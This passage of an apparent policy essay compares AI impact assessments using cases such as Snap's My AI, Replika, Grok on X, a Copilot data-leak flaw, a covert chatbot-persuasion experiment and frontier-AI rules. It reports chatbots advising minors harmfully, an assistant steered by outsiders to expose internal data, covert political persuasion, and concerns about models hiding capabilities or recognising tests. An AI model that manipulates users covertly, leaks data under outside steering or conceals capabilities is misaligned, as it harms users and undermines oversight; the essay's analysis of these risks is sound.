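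Utah later unredacted large parts of its complaint against Snap. In them, the state alleges that senior engineering managers at Snap called the launch of My AI "reckless" because of insufficient testing, according to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*. It also alleges that employees warned that people could trick the chatbot into saying almost anything. If the quotations are accurate and in context, an engineer might have told the ICO something different from what the senior executive said in the statement it relied on.

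West Virginia sued Snap in November 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *McCuskey sues Snapchat for child safety, cites two deaths*). Its complaint draws on tests that The Washington Post had reported. *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the tests, in which My AI allegedly told a tester posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and gave romantic advice to a tester posing as a 12-year-old who planned to meet a 31-year-old man. These answers fall within the risk that Snap's fifth DPIA called probable. Snap had therefore identified the right kind of harm by then, but whether it tested the chatbot enough and whether the safeguards worked remain in dispute.

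Both states also allege that My AI could use a child's location even when the child had turned on Ghost Mode, which hides a user's location from friends. Snap told the ICO that it passes on a user's city only with the user's permission. Both accounts can be true, because a teenager may let Snap see their location and still believe that Ghost Mode hides it from everything in the app. The fifth DPIA identified the risk that location data could help somebody find a user, but any rating of that risk depends on how well teenagers understand Ghost Mode.

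### The lawsuits against Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Parents in Colorado, New York and Texas brought similar cases, claiming that the service's characters had encouraged emotional dependence, self-harm or violent thoughts.

Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the terms (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*). No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed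 to Setzer's death.

Kentucky sued the company in 2026, partly over its chatbot's human-like design. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first lawsuit by a state against an AI chatbot, although Utah's earlier suit against Snap included claims about its My AI chatbot.

Character.AI has published no assessment from before its launch. The only official finding about its assessment is the Italian regulator's fine of July 2026, which was partly for a late DPIA. That finding does not address whether the DPIA covered suicide or dependence. A trial might have made the company's internal risk documents public, as Utah's complaint did with remarks by Snap's engineers. The settlements may have been right for the families, but they make it less likely that the public will learn what the company had foreseen.

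An assessor could have foreseen emotional dependence at the time. Snap identified this risk in its DPIA of November 2023, before Setzer's death, even though its chatbot was much less focused on companionship than Character.AI's. Character.AI could not have learned from that example, because the ICO did not publish its account of Snap's DPIA until June 2024.

### The Italian decision on Replika

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) blocked it in Italy after journalists reported on tests of the app. Luka promptly cut off access for Italian users.

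Luka said Replika was only for adults and that the app had checked ages even before the block. The Garante's final findings, in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), were that registration required only a name, an email address and a gender, and that the chatbot continued conversations even when users made it clear they were children. Minors therefore risked receiving sexually explicit answers. The decision also mentions foreign press reports of self-harm associated with the chatbot, but does not establish that Replika caused any.

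Luka sent the Garante an undated, unsigned DPIA in May 2023. The Garante could not tell whether Luka had written it before the block, so it gave the document little weight as evidence that Luka had chosen its legal bases in time. In the DPIA, Luka also relied on legitimate interest for developing the model without giving the required reasoning. The published decision doesn't describe what, if anything, the DPIA contained about children.

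The Garante nevertheless concluded that Luka "did not assess, ex ante" the risks from minors using the service. It inferred this from the product, reasoning that a company that had considered the risk would have checked ages or blocked users who said they were 12. The ICO, by contrast, had accepted Snap's account of what its staff had considered. The Garante's inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company may consider a risk and decide to accept it. As in the case against OpenAI, the Garante did not find a breach of the duty to carry out a DPIA.

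It did, however, test the safeguards. By July 2023 Luka had described an age check at registration, a 24-hour wait for anyone who failed it, and software that would spot minors from their language. In April 2025 the checks still had large holes:

- A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the app.
- The 24-hour wait did not work in a browser's private mode.
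- If a user plainly stated that they were under 18, the app merely asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

According to the Garante's May 2025 press release, the regulator fined Luka €5 million and opened a second inquiry, which covers how Luka assessed risks while training the model. Luka's letters had given the impression that the problem was largely solved. Luka appealed, and no ruling appears to be public.

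### Grok and the duty to assess new features

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used Grok to make sexualised versions of photos of real people, some of them children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 at least, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must do so every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Unlike the GDPR, the DSA does not limit this assessment to harm from processing personal data. The platforms must also publish reports on their assessments and pay for independent audits.

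On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). According to the version of the announcement that IT-Online carried, the Commission considers that X's duties include sending it a special report on Grok's features before deploying them. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it had not found a breach. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

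Whether X owed that report could depend on two points of law. The first is whether Grok falls within the scope of X's assessment. The DSA covers a platform's "related systems" without defining them. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reads the term broadly because the law mentions algorithmic systems and a chatbot is one. Vergnolle found that Grok exists in three variants and concluded that it was either part of X's service or a related system. That conclusion is persuasive for the Grok that answers people on X, but less so for a separate app.

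The other question is whether the new features were likely to have a "critical" impact. The risk of sexual images made without consent was already well documented, as MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* points out, and on X an image could reach a large audience soon after it was made. X could still argue that it did not expect a critical impact. But the Commission had asked X for information about Grok in September 2025, according to IT-Online, so neither side had overlooked the chatbot.

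X published three annual reports before the scandal. In the third, X (2025) concluded that its controls reduced the risk in most areas to low or medium. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) found that the reports treated generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name Grok. According to Vergnolle, one of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

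That rating may have been defensible for the material X had in mind. One safeguard it listed was hashing, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known illegal images. A picture that Grok has just generated is not among those known images. X also listed proactive detection, which can in principle catch new images, but it would still have needed to reassess the rating once its own chatbot could produce them. The reported size of Grok's safety team also casts doubt on the rating. Vergnolle writes that internal documents suggest the team had two or three people for most of 2025, while estimates put monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year.

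In its 2026 report, published after the scandal, X acknowledges that AI features can make intimate images easier to fake, but treats this mostly as a problem of content made elsewhere, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. A company under investigation has a reason not to write that its own product was the source. This is a weakness of published assessments, although publication also lets outsiders notice the omission.

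### A security flaw in an office assistant

In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an outsider obtain an organisation's internal data. Microsoft fixed it, and nobody is publicly known to have lost data through it.

Assessments of Copilot had identified a related risk, that too many employees can open certain documents, which is usually addressed by correcting access permissions. But an outsider who can steer Copilot may reach documents that the employee using it is entitled to see. A DPIA could therefore list "unauthorised access", name good permissions as the safeguard, and still miss this route. Specialists found it by trying to break the product.

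### The five cases side by side

| Product | Did the law require an assessment? | Made before launch? | Harm named? | Rating of the harm | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My AI | Yes, in the UK | Yes | Before launch, only a higher risk to teenagers in general; unsuitable content by the fifth version | First recorded as high, by mistake according to Snap; later medium after safeguards | Allegations: FTC referral, lawsuits by Utah and West Virginia |
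| Character.AI | Yes, in the EU | Late, according to the Garante | Unknown | Unknown | Allegations: families' cases settled in principle, Kentucky's suit. Finding: Italian fine |
| Replika | Very probably, under the GDPR | Unknown; the DPIA has no date | Risks to minors not assessed in advance, according to the Garante | Unknown | Finding: €5 million fine, under appeal |
| Grok on X | Yes, in the Commission's view | Annual reports, yes; special report on Grok, unknown | Child abuse images, yes; Grok as their source, no | Low | Investigation open, no finding |
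| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Usually, from each customer | Varies; mostly unknown | Leaks through loose permissions, yes; this route, unknown | Unknown | Microsoft fixed the flaw |

The table cannot show how often assessments fail, because it includes products only if something went wrong. Suppose that ten of 1,000 chatbots with an assessment caused serious harm, compared with 50 of 1,000 similar chatbots without one. The assessments would probably have prevented about 40 harms, but a list of scandals among the assessed products would show only the ten failures.

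Prevented harms rarely leave a public record. If a team drops a feature after a meeting about its DPIA, there is no victim, no lawsuit and usually no announcement. The closest to a visible success among these cases is Snap's decision to restore its warning about sensitive information, but nobody has shown that users shared less of it as a result.

Few of the documents are open to inspection. X's reports are public and the ICO described Snap's DPIA at length, but the other three rows are mostly "unknown". Hindsight also biases the comparison, because a reader who already knows what a chatbot told a teenager will easily read it into a phrase as broad as "inappropriate answers". A regulator could run a fairer test by collecting a random sample of assessments before launch and comparing them with complaints and incidents a year later. The sample would also include products that caused no trouble.

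### Five kinds of failure

The cases show that assessments can fail for different reasons. A company may not do an assessment, may leave out the harm, may identify it but judge it acceptable, or may rely on safeguards that don't work. The regulator may also fail to enforce the rules. One product can have several of these problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The simplest failure is that no assessment exists when the product launches. The Garante found that Character.AI's DPIA came late, and X would be another example if the Commission establishes that it owed a special report on Grok and sent none. Regulators could deal with much of this with little effort by having companies register a dated copy of the assessment before launch, which the regulator would not have to read. Registration would not improve the assessment itself, but it would have settled whether Luka wrote its DPIA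 before or after the block, and made it impossible to write one afterwards and present it as older.

X's reports are the clearest example of an assessment that leaves out the harm, because they covered child abuse images in general but not the chatbot that could create them. Vergnolle proposes that the Commission, rather than companies, define which connected services a platform must include. Assessors also need a way to learn from other companies' mistakes. Scott and Jahangir found that Google's 2026 report added the risks of people turning to AI with thoughts of suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A shared, regularly updated list of known harms would spare each company from discovering them separately, but it would help little with new harms.

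A better list of harms would not help where the company has already named the harm and judged it acceptable. X rated child abuse material as a low risk, and the first four versions of Snap's DPIA recorded a high risk to teenagers as accepted. In such cases somebody independent should check the rating, as the DSA's audits provide. Pornhub's auditor rejected the site's reasons for not introducing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The site still refused to introduce them, so an auditor can expose a poor judgement but cannot overrule it. Companies could also replace a rating of "medium", which nobody can prove wrong, with a testable prediction such as "fewer than one in 10,000 conversations with a minor will include sexual content".

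Finding safeguards that don't work requires testing the product, because the paperwork may be flawless. Replika's age checks sounded reasonable, but users could bypass them by opening a private browser window. The Copilot flaw was also a failure of safeguards, but one that only specialists were likely to find. Testing has to continue after launch, because users discover ways around safeguards and the product changes. Long-known risks can also persist. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of them using AI-made images of public figures. The Commission believes that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports while the safeguards remained weak. Meta can still contest this, and the case concerns advertising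 rather than a chatbot, but it is a reason not to assume that a risk is under control because it appears in the report every year.

The last problem is enforcement, which the company's assessment cannot solve. The FTC's referral has led to no visible case, a court annulled the Italian fine on OpenAI without examining the substance, and the Grok investigation had produced no decision after more than ten months. The delay isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, since a rushed decision might not survive an appeal. Vergnolle also notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the DSA less. She asks whether the EU needed its new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the same week as her article, or should have enforced the rules it already had. Regulators still have to enforce the ban, but they can now object to the tool itself without first arguing about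 whether a company assessed the risk properly.

Temporary orders can work much faster than fines. In February 2023 the Garante blocked Replika based on press reports and its own preliminary checks, before it had seen the company's DPIA, and Luka promptly cut off access in Italy. The fine came more than two years later and is still under appeal. The block probably helped an Italian 13-year-old at the time more than the fine did.

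## Kinds of harm that the methods handle badly

A careful and honest team can still misjudge a harm because of how the assessment is built. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied impact assessments in several fields and found that an "impact" is something an organisation has learned to measure as a stand-in for harm. They saw a risk that organisations assessing algorithms would pick measures that make sense internally but are far removed from what people experience.

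A typical row in a DPIA describes harm to one person from the way one organisation's product handles that person's data. This format works well for a leaked medical record, but much less well for harms that are rare and enormous, small and widespread, or unrelated to anyone's data.

### Rare harms to very many people

Suppose two AI systems could each develop a fault that leads banks to blacklist people wrongly. One has a 50% chance of doing this to 1,000 people, and the other has a 0.1% chance of doing it to 10 million. Multiplying the chance by the number of people gives the expected number harmed:

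- 0.5 × 1,000 = 500
- 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000

The rare fault is twenty times worse by this measure, but the ICO's scales don't reflect that. On the three-step scale, the ICO's sample DPIA for a children's game rates a possible, significant harm as medium, and Snap rated a probable one as high. The common fault would therefore be medium or high, depending on which word the assessor chooses for 50%. Snap rated a remote, significant harm as medium, so the rare fault would at best get the same rating as the common one. Under the ICO's rule that a high risk must be more than remote, the rare fault could not be rated high, however many people it affected.

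The ICO has used a finer scale for its own projects, in which staff score probability and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The scale appears in the *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for the ICO's email newsletter, signed off by a director in August 2021. One example of an impact of 4 is being blacklisted by financial institutions.

| Measure | 50% chance of harming 1,000 people | 0.1% chance of harming 10 million people |
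|---|---|---|
| Expected number harmed | 500 | 10,000 |
| ICO three-step scale, significant harm | Medium or high | Medium at most |
| ICO internal five-step scale, impact of 4 | 3 × 4 = 12, amber | 1 × 4 = 4, green |

Staff may accept a green risk routinely, but they may accept an amber risk only occasionally and under regular review. The regulator's scale therefore ranks the two faults in the wrong order.

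One reason is that the scale defines impact by what happens to an individual, from no discernible effect to death, so ten million victims score the same as one. The other is that the lowest probability band runs from 0 to 5%, so a one-in-a-million chance scores the same as one in 25. A harm in that band can score at most 5 (1 × 5), which is amber, so even a 4% chance of killing every user would not require prior consultation, which the template requires only for red. By comparison, the highest score in the newsletter assessment was 10, for emailing people whose old consent the ICO had not renewed.

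The ICO's reviewers told the newsletter team to delete a remark about how little data the system held, because a breach would affect many people. The team agreed, but a nearly identical remark is still in the risk table. Deleting it would not have changed the score.

Counting people helps only if the scale goes high enough. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Impact Characterization Table* (2017), a form for health impact assessments, lets assessors rate magnitude by the number of people affected, but its top step is "thousands". Although that may be enough for a new road, it would put nearly every fault in a chatbot with a billion users in the same category. Scales for probability and number of people would work better if each step were ten times the last and assessors added the two scores instead of multiplying them.

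The UN Guiding Principles work better here than the risk matrix, because severity includes the number of people affected and takes priority over likelihood. An HRIA team that follows them should therefore notice that the rare fault could harm 10,000 times as many people, and should not dismiss it just because it is unlikely. But the Principles do not specify how unlikely a disaster must be before a company may prioritize other harms. A team that always put severity first could spend its whole budget on one-in-a-billion catastrophes and neglect less severe harms that happen every day, such as a chatbot insulting users.

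The 0.1% chance is hard to verify because companies have no track record for events that have never happened, and an invented probability can look like a measurement. This is a strong reason not to rely on one exact figure, but a weaker reason not to do the calculation. The rare fault would still match the common one in expected harm if its true chance were 0.005%, so the estimate could be up to twenty times too high without making the common fault the more harmful of the two. An assessor can give a range and check whether the ranking changes within it.

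Assessors can also examine worst cases without estimating probabilities. The ICO's *Assessing likelihood and magnitude of impacts*, written for services that children use, suggests working through best, likely and worst scenarios, or starting from a bad outcome and tracing its possible causes. It also tells companies to consider the scale of an impact as well as its severity, but then refers them to the ordinary DPIA matrix, which has no separate axis for scale.

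### Small effects on very many people

The ICO's *Proposed data protection harms scale* (2025) usually rates annoyance, worry or mild distress as low harm if it happens once, passes quickly and has no wider effects. Its example is someone who receives one more promotional email after unsubscribing. That rating is sensible for one person, but assessors would miss the combined harm of a million such emails unless they added it up.

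Political persuasion by chatbots is a useful test because researchers have measured a small effect of this kind. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered an opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without this covert persuasion, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

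The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The covert arguments shifted 1% of votes, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

The 95% confidence interval for the 1% figure runs from 1.6 percentage points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended direction, so the experiment does not establish that any votes would change. The result on the finer scale is barely statistically significant in a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction.

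Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be much less able to persuade people covertly than many fear. The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform partway through. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages but were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, which would be a drawback for a company that tried this.

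A shift of this size could matter in a close election, so the researchers do not call the effect harmless. The study could overstate the effect, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and few are likely to have had firm views on basic income, which probably made persuasion easier than usual. It could also understate the effect, because the instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study.

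On the ICO's internal scale, a shift of 0.05 points would surely get the lowest impact score, "no discernible impact on individuals". Even if the shift were certain, the total would be 5 out of 25. Yet among 100 million voters, a shift of one percentage point is a million votes. Given the study's margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from 1.6 million votes away from the chatbot's side to 3.7 million towards it. These vote estimates are only a rough guide, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each user believed. A company trying to win a referendum would push everybody the same way, and users who already agreed would have no vote to change.

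An assessor may still rate such a harm high if it is likely and widespread enough, but must first discover it. Complaints are little use, because nobody complains about a shift of a twentieth of a point. The ICO warns that user feedback is poor evidence of effects that children can't see, such as those of algorithms. An experiment is expensive. To reduce the margin of error on the imaginary vote to one percentage point, Velez and colleagues would have needed about 18,000 respondents at the end instead of 2,566. A council could not do this for its DPIA, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

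An HRIA can again record the result better, because a team that rates gravity and number of people separately can write "very slight" beside "100 million". The team would still have to decide how serious the harm is overall.

### Harms without personal data, and harms to non-users

Defenders of the DPIA can point out that it covers rights other than privacy. Article 35(1) of the GDPR also refers to "natural persons", which means all people, not only customers.

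Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) can cover more harms than critics sometimes assume. A chatbot processes a user's question to answer it, so dangerous advice to that user can reasonably count as a risk of the processing, as harmful answers did in Snap's final DPIA. DPIAs can also cover many non-users. When someone on X asked Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, the photograph was her personal data even if she had never opened an account.

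But Article 35(7) requires an assessment only of risks to "data subjects". If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing fake bank message and sends it to thousands of strangers, the people who lose their savings are natural persons, but the chatbot never handled their data. A generous assessor might include them, but the wording of Article 35(7) supports leaving them out.

| Harm | Position in a DPIA |
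|---|---|
| A user follows a chatbot's bad advice about their own illness | Covered on a broad reading, because the chatbot processed the question |
| Grok makes a sexual image from a stranger's photograph | Covered, because the photograph is the stranger's data |
| People lose money to a scam message that a chatbot wrote for somebody else | Probably outside, unless the fraudster used their data |
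| People stop believing genuine photographs because fakes are common | Optional at most, and only if the loss of trust comes from processing personal data |

The last row depends on the ICO's remark that the effects of processing on society, such as a loss of public trust, may be relevant. An organisation can therefore discuss these effects in its DPIA, but it does not clearly break a rule by leaving them out.

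Children's rights cover less when a data protection regulator applies them. The ICO's *Risk assessment and age assurance* tells companies to use the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to identify risks, but only those from processing personal information, a limit the Convention itself does not have. A CRIA would naturally consider whether an evening with a chatbot replaces play or sleep, but a company using the ICO's framework could reasonably leave that out.

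There is a good case for limiting the scope of a DPIA. Data protection officers specialise in data, and a DPIA that had to cover all of a product's effects on society would probably cover most of them badly. Other laws also deal with fraud, unsafe products and illegal content. But the HRIA, which has no such limit, is mostly voluntary, so a company can do everything the GDPR requires without ever considering the people who received the fraudster's message.

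### Systems that are harmless one at a time

Even a perfect assessment of one product can miss a harm that arises only when many organisations use similar products. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the ten programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all of them reject the same qualified person is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, so someone rejected by one employer will soon find work at another. If all ten are built on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%, and the people rejected may never learn why nobody in the industry will hire them. Each employer's DPIA would show the same 10% rate of wrongful rejection in both cases.

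Rare harms add up across products. If 100 unrelated products each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Each product's assessor could correctly call the risk remote, but a government responsible for all 100 products should expect a disaster about once a decade.

The ICO says a group of controllers may carry out a joint DPIA, for instance for an industry-wide initiative. The ten employers could assess their shared model together and would find the problem quite easily. But they may be competitors, they may not know that their suppliers use the same model, and none of them has to propose a joint assessment. The model's developer is better placed to notice the problem because it knows which companies buy access. BSR's study of the value chain at least gives an assessor a reason to ask the developer,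 though it does not calculate the effect of many deployers making the same choice.

### Assessors with a stake in the launch

The people who carry out an assessment usually work for the organisation that wants to launch the product. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst accepts that this is hard to avoid. Developers alone have much of the necessary information, so an assessment rule depends on their willing cooperation. But he expects companies' desire to make money and avoid liability to influence how they apply the rule. He therefore doubts that assessments will soon lead companies to prevent much harm early on. He is more hopeful about the records that assessments create, because regulators can learn from those even if companies comply only in part.

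The DPIA rules give the organisation considerable freedom in weighing risks. It may consider the cost of a safeguard, and the ICO accepts that the benefits of the processing can justify even a high risk, as long as the organisation consults the regulator first. Those benefits can include the organisation's own, so a company can weigh its revenue against a risk to its users. The ICO says that if a service children use has a high risk the company cannot reduce, failing to consult may count against the company in later regulatory action. That is a sensible deterrent, but the company still decides whether to rate the risk as high.

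The ICO's assessment of its newsletter is a small example of what a second opinion can add. The communications team drafted it, and a forum of the ICO's own data protection specialists reviewed it in July 2021 and made 15 recommendations. The specialists noticed, for instance, that the team had written that all data stayed on servers in the UK, but had mentioned Ireland and Poland elsewhere in the document. They also told the team to add the risk from old contact lists, which was the only risk rated above low in the final version.

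The team accepted 14 of the recommendations in full. The other was to renew people's consent, which the team agreed to look into only after the next newsletter went out. The director of communications, whose department sends the newsletter, then signed off the remaining risk. One newsletter proves little about chatbots, but the ICO enforces these rules and had no large profit at stake, and it still delayed the safeguard for the largest risk to meet a deadline. A company with investors and competitors would be under far more pressure.

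The reviewers also worked for the ICO, and they found most of the problems by reading the document closely. This weakens the argument that only the project team can judge a project. But the reviewers depended on the team for facts such as how long the system kept records of clicks, and they could not have noticed a false answer that was consistent with the rest of the document.

Outsiders can sometimes obtain the facts themselves. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could detect it by asking the same questions regularly and watching for more political replies. If the chatbot argued against each user's own opinion, as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did, the auditors would need test accounts with different opinions. They would still need the company's logs and internal instructions to learn how many real users had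 received such answers and whether the company had intended it.

Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2021), are more optimistic about the DPIA than Selbst is about assessments generally. They argue that a company can use what it learns from its assessment in the explanations it owes to the people affected. But they consider it a weakness that companies need not publish a DPIA and that outsiders have little part in it. Publication would help with some of the harms above, such as rare faults, because anyone could redo the arithmetic from the estimated chance and the number of people. It would help less with persuasion, because the company first has to run the experiment.

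A regulator could also have the company supply the number of users, the test results and the known failures, and have somebody with no stake in the launch rate the risk as low, medium or high. This would be too expensive for every school and council, so it makes most sense for products with millions of users. The company could still withhold an awkward test result, but hiding a fact is easier to prove and punish than choosing a convenient rating.

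## Whether these assessments can serve as a model for frontier AI

Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess dangers that a DPIA mostly leaves out, such as help with building a biological weapon. California has required similar assessments since January 2026. Anyone who wants to apply the older assessments to frontier AI therefore has to show what those assessments would add to these rules.

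### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A systemic risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could seriously affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole across the EU. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

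The European Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how developers can meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer identifies the systemic risks of its model, estimates how likely and severe each is, and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's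 *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers should go through these steps for every major decision, such as a large training run or a release.

The Code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code's examples include privacy, discrimination, public mental health and images of child sexual abuse. Its coverage of human rights and children is therefore less secure than its coverage of weapons. A developer must assess the risk of biological weapons, but it can decide that teenagers' emotional reliance on its chatbot is not "systemic" and assess it no further.

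Elsewhere, the AI Act protects rights by placing duties on other organisations or banning particular products. Deployers will not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment until 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission is accepting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material was due to apply from 2 December 2026.

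A developer that has signed the Code must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The developer has two days to report that the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days to report a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

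The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk summarises an open letter warning EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

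### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

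A "catastrophic" risk under California's SB 53 is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control. The definition does not mention human rights or children, and it does not add up harm across separate incidents. A chatbot that encouraged many teenagers to harm themselves, one at a time, would therefore not count, though California has a separate law on companion chatbots.

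SB 53 was still in force in late 2026, but Congress could override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have displaced much state law. Mowshowitz also reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both accounts can be true, because every company has a reason to promise little under a law that makes companies follow rules they write themselves.

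### The rules compared

| | DPIA | HRIA | CRIA | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Likely high risk from personal data | Mostly company policy | Mostly company or government policy | A model with systemic risk | A frontier model, whether released or used internally |
| Object assessed | One kind of processing | A product, company, sale or country | A product or policy that affects children | A model, from development onwards | Models and the developer's procedures |
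| Harms covered | Harm to data subjects from the processing | Harm to any human right | Harm to any right in the UN Convention, and benefits | Four compulsory risks, plus others the developer finds | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes |
| Evidence | Descriptions and reasons; testing optional | Research, interviews, consultation | Research and children's views | Model tests, risk modelling, monitoring | Whatever the developer's framework provides for |
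| Threshold for stopping | High residual risk: consult the regulator first | None fixed | None fixed | The developer's own limits; no release above them | The developer's own limits |
| Outside review | Only if the regulator is consulted or investigates | Optional | Optional | Independent evaluators, with exemptions; AI Office | Optional, but the developer must disclose it |
| Publication | Not required | Full text not required | Not required of companies | A summary, where needed to manage the risk | Framework and summaries, with redactions |
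| Updating | When the risk changes | Continuing due diligence | No fixed date for companies | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries about every three months |

The frontier rules are stronger than the older impact assessments on testing and updating. A regulator can accept a DPIA without testing the product, as in Snap's case, while the Code makes tests of the model a central part of the evidence. The older assessments cover far more of the harms that people already suffer. Under both, the company usually decides how much risk is too much.

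### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers February to July. It examines three dangers: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. None of the three sections is about privacy, discrimination or children.

The section on misalignment divides its conclusion into numbered claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from the problems that remain. A reader can accept one claim and dispute another, which is impossible with a table cell that contains only "medium". The report also lists its limitations, including that models may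 recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

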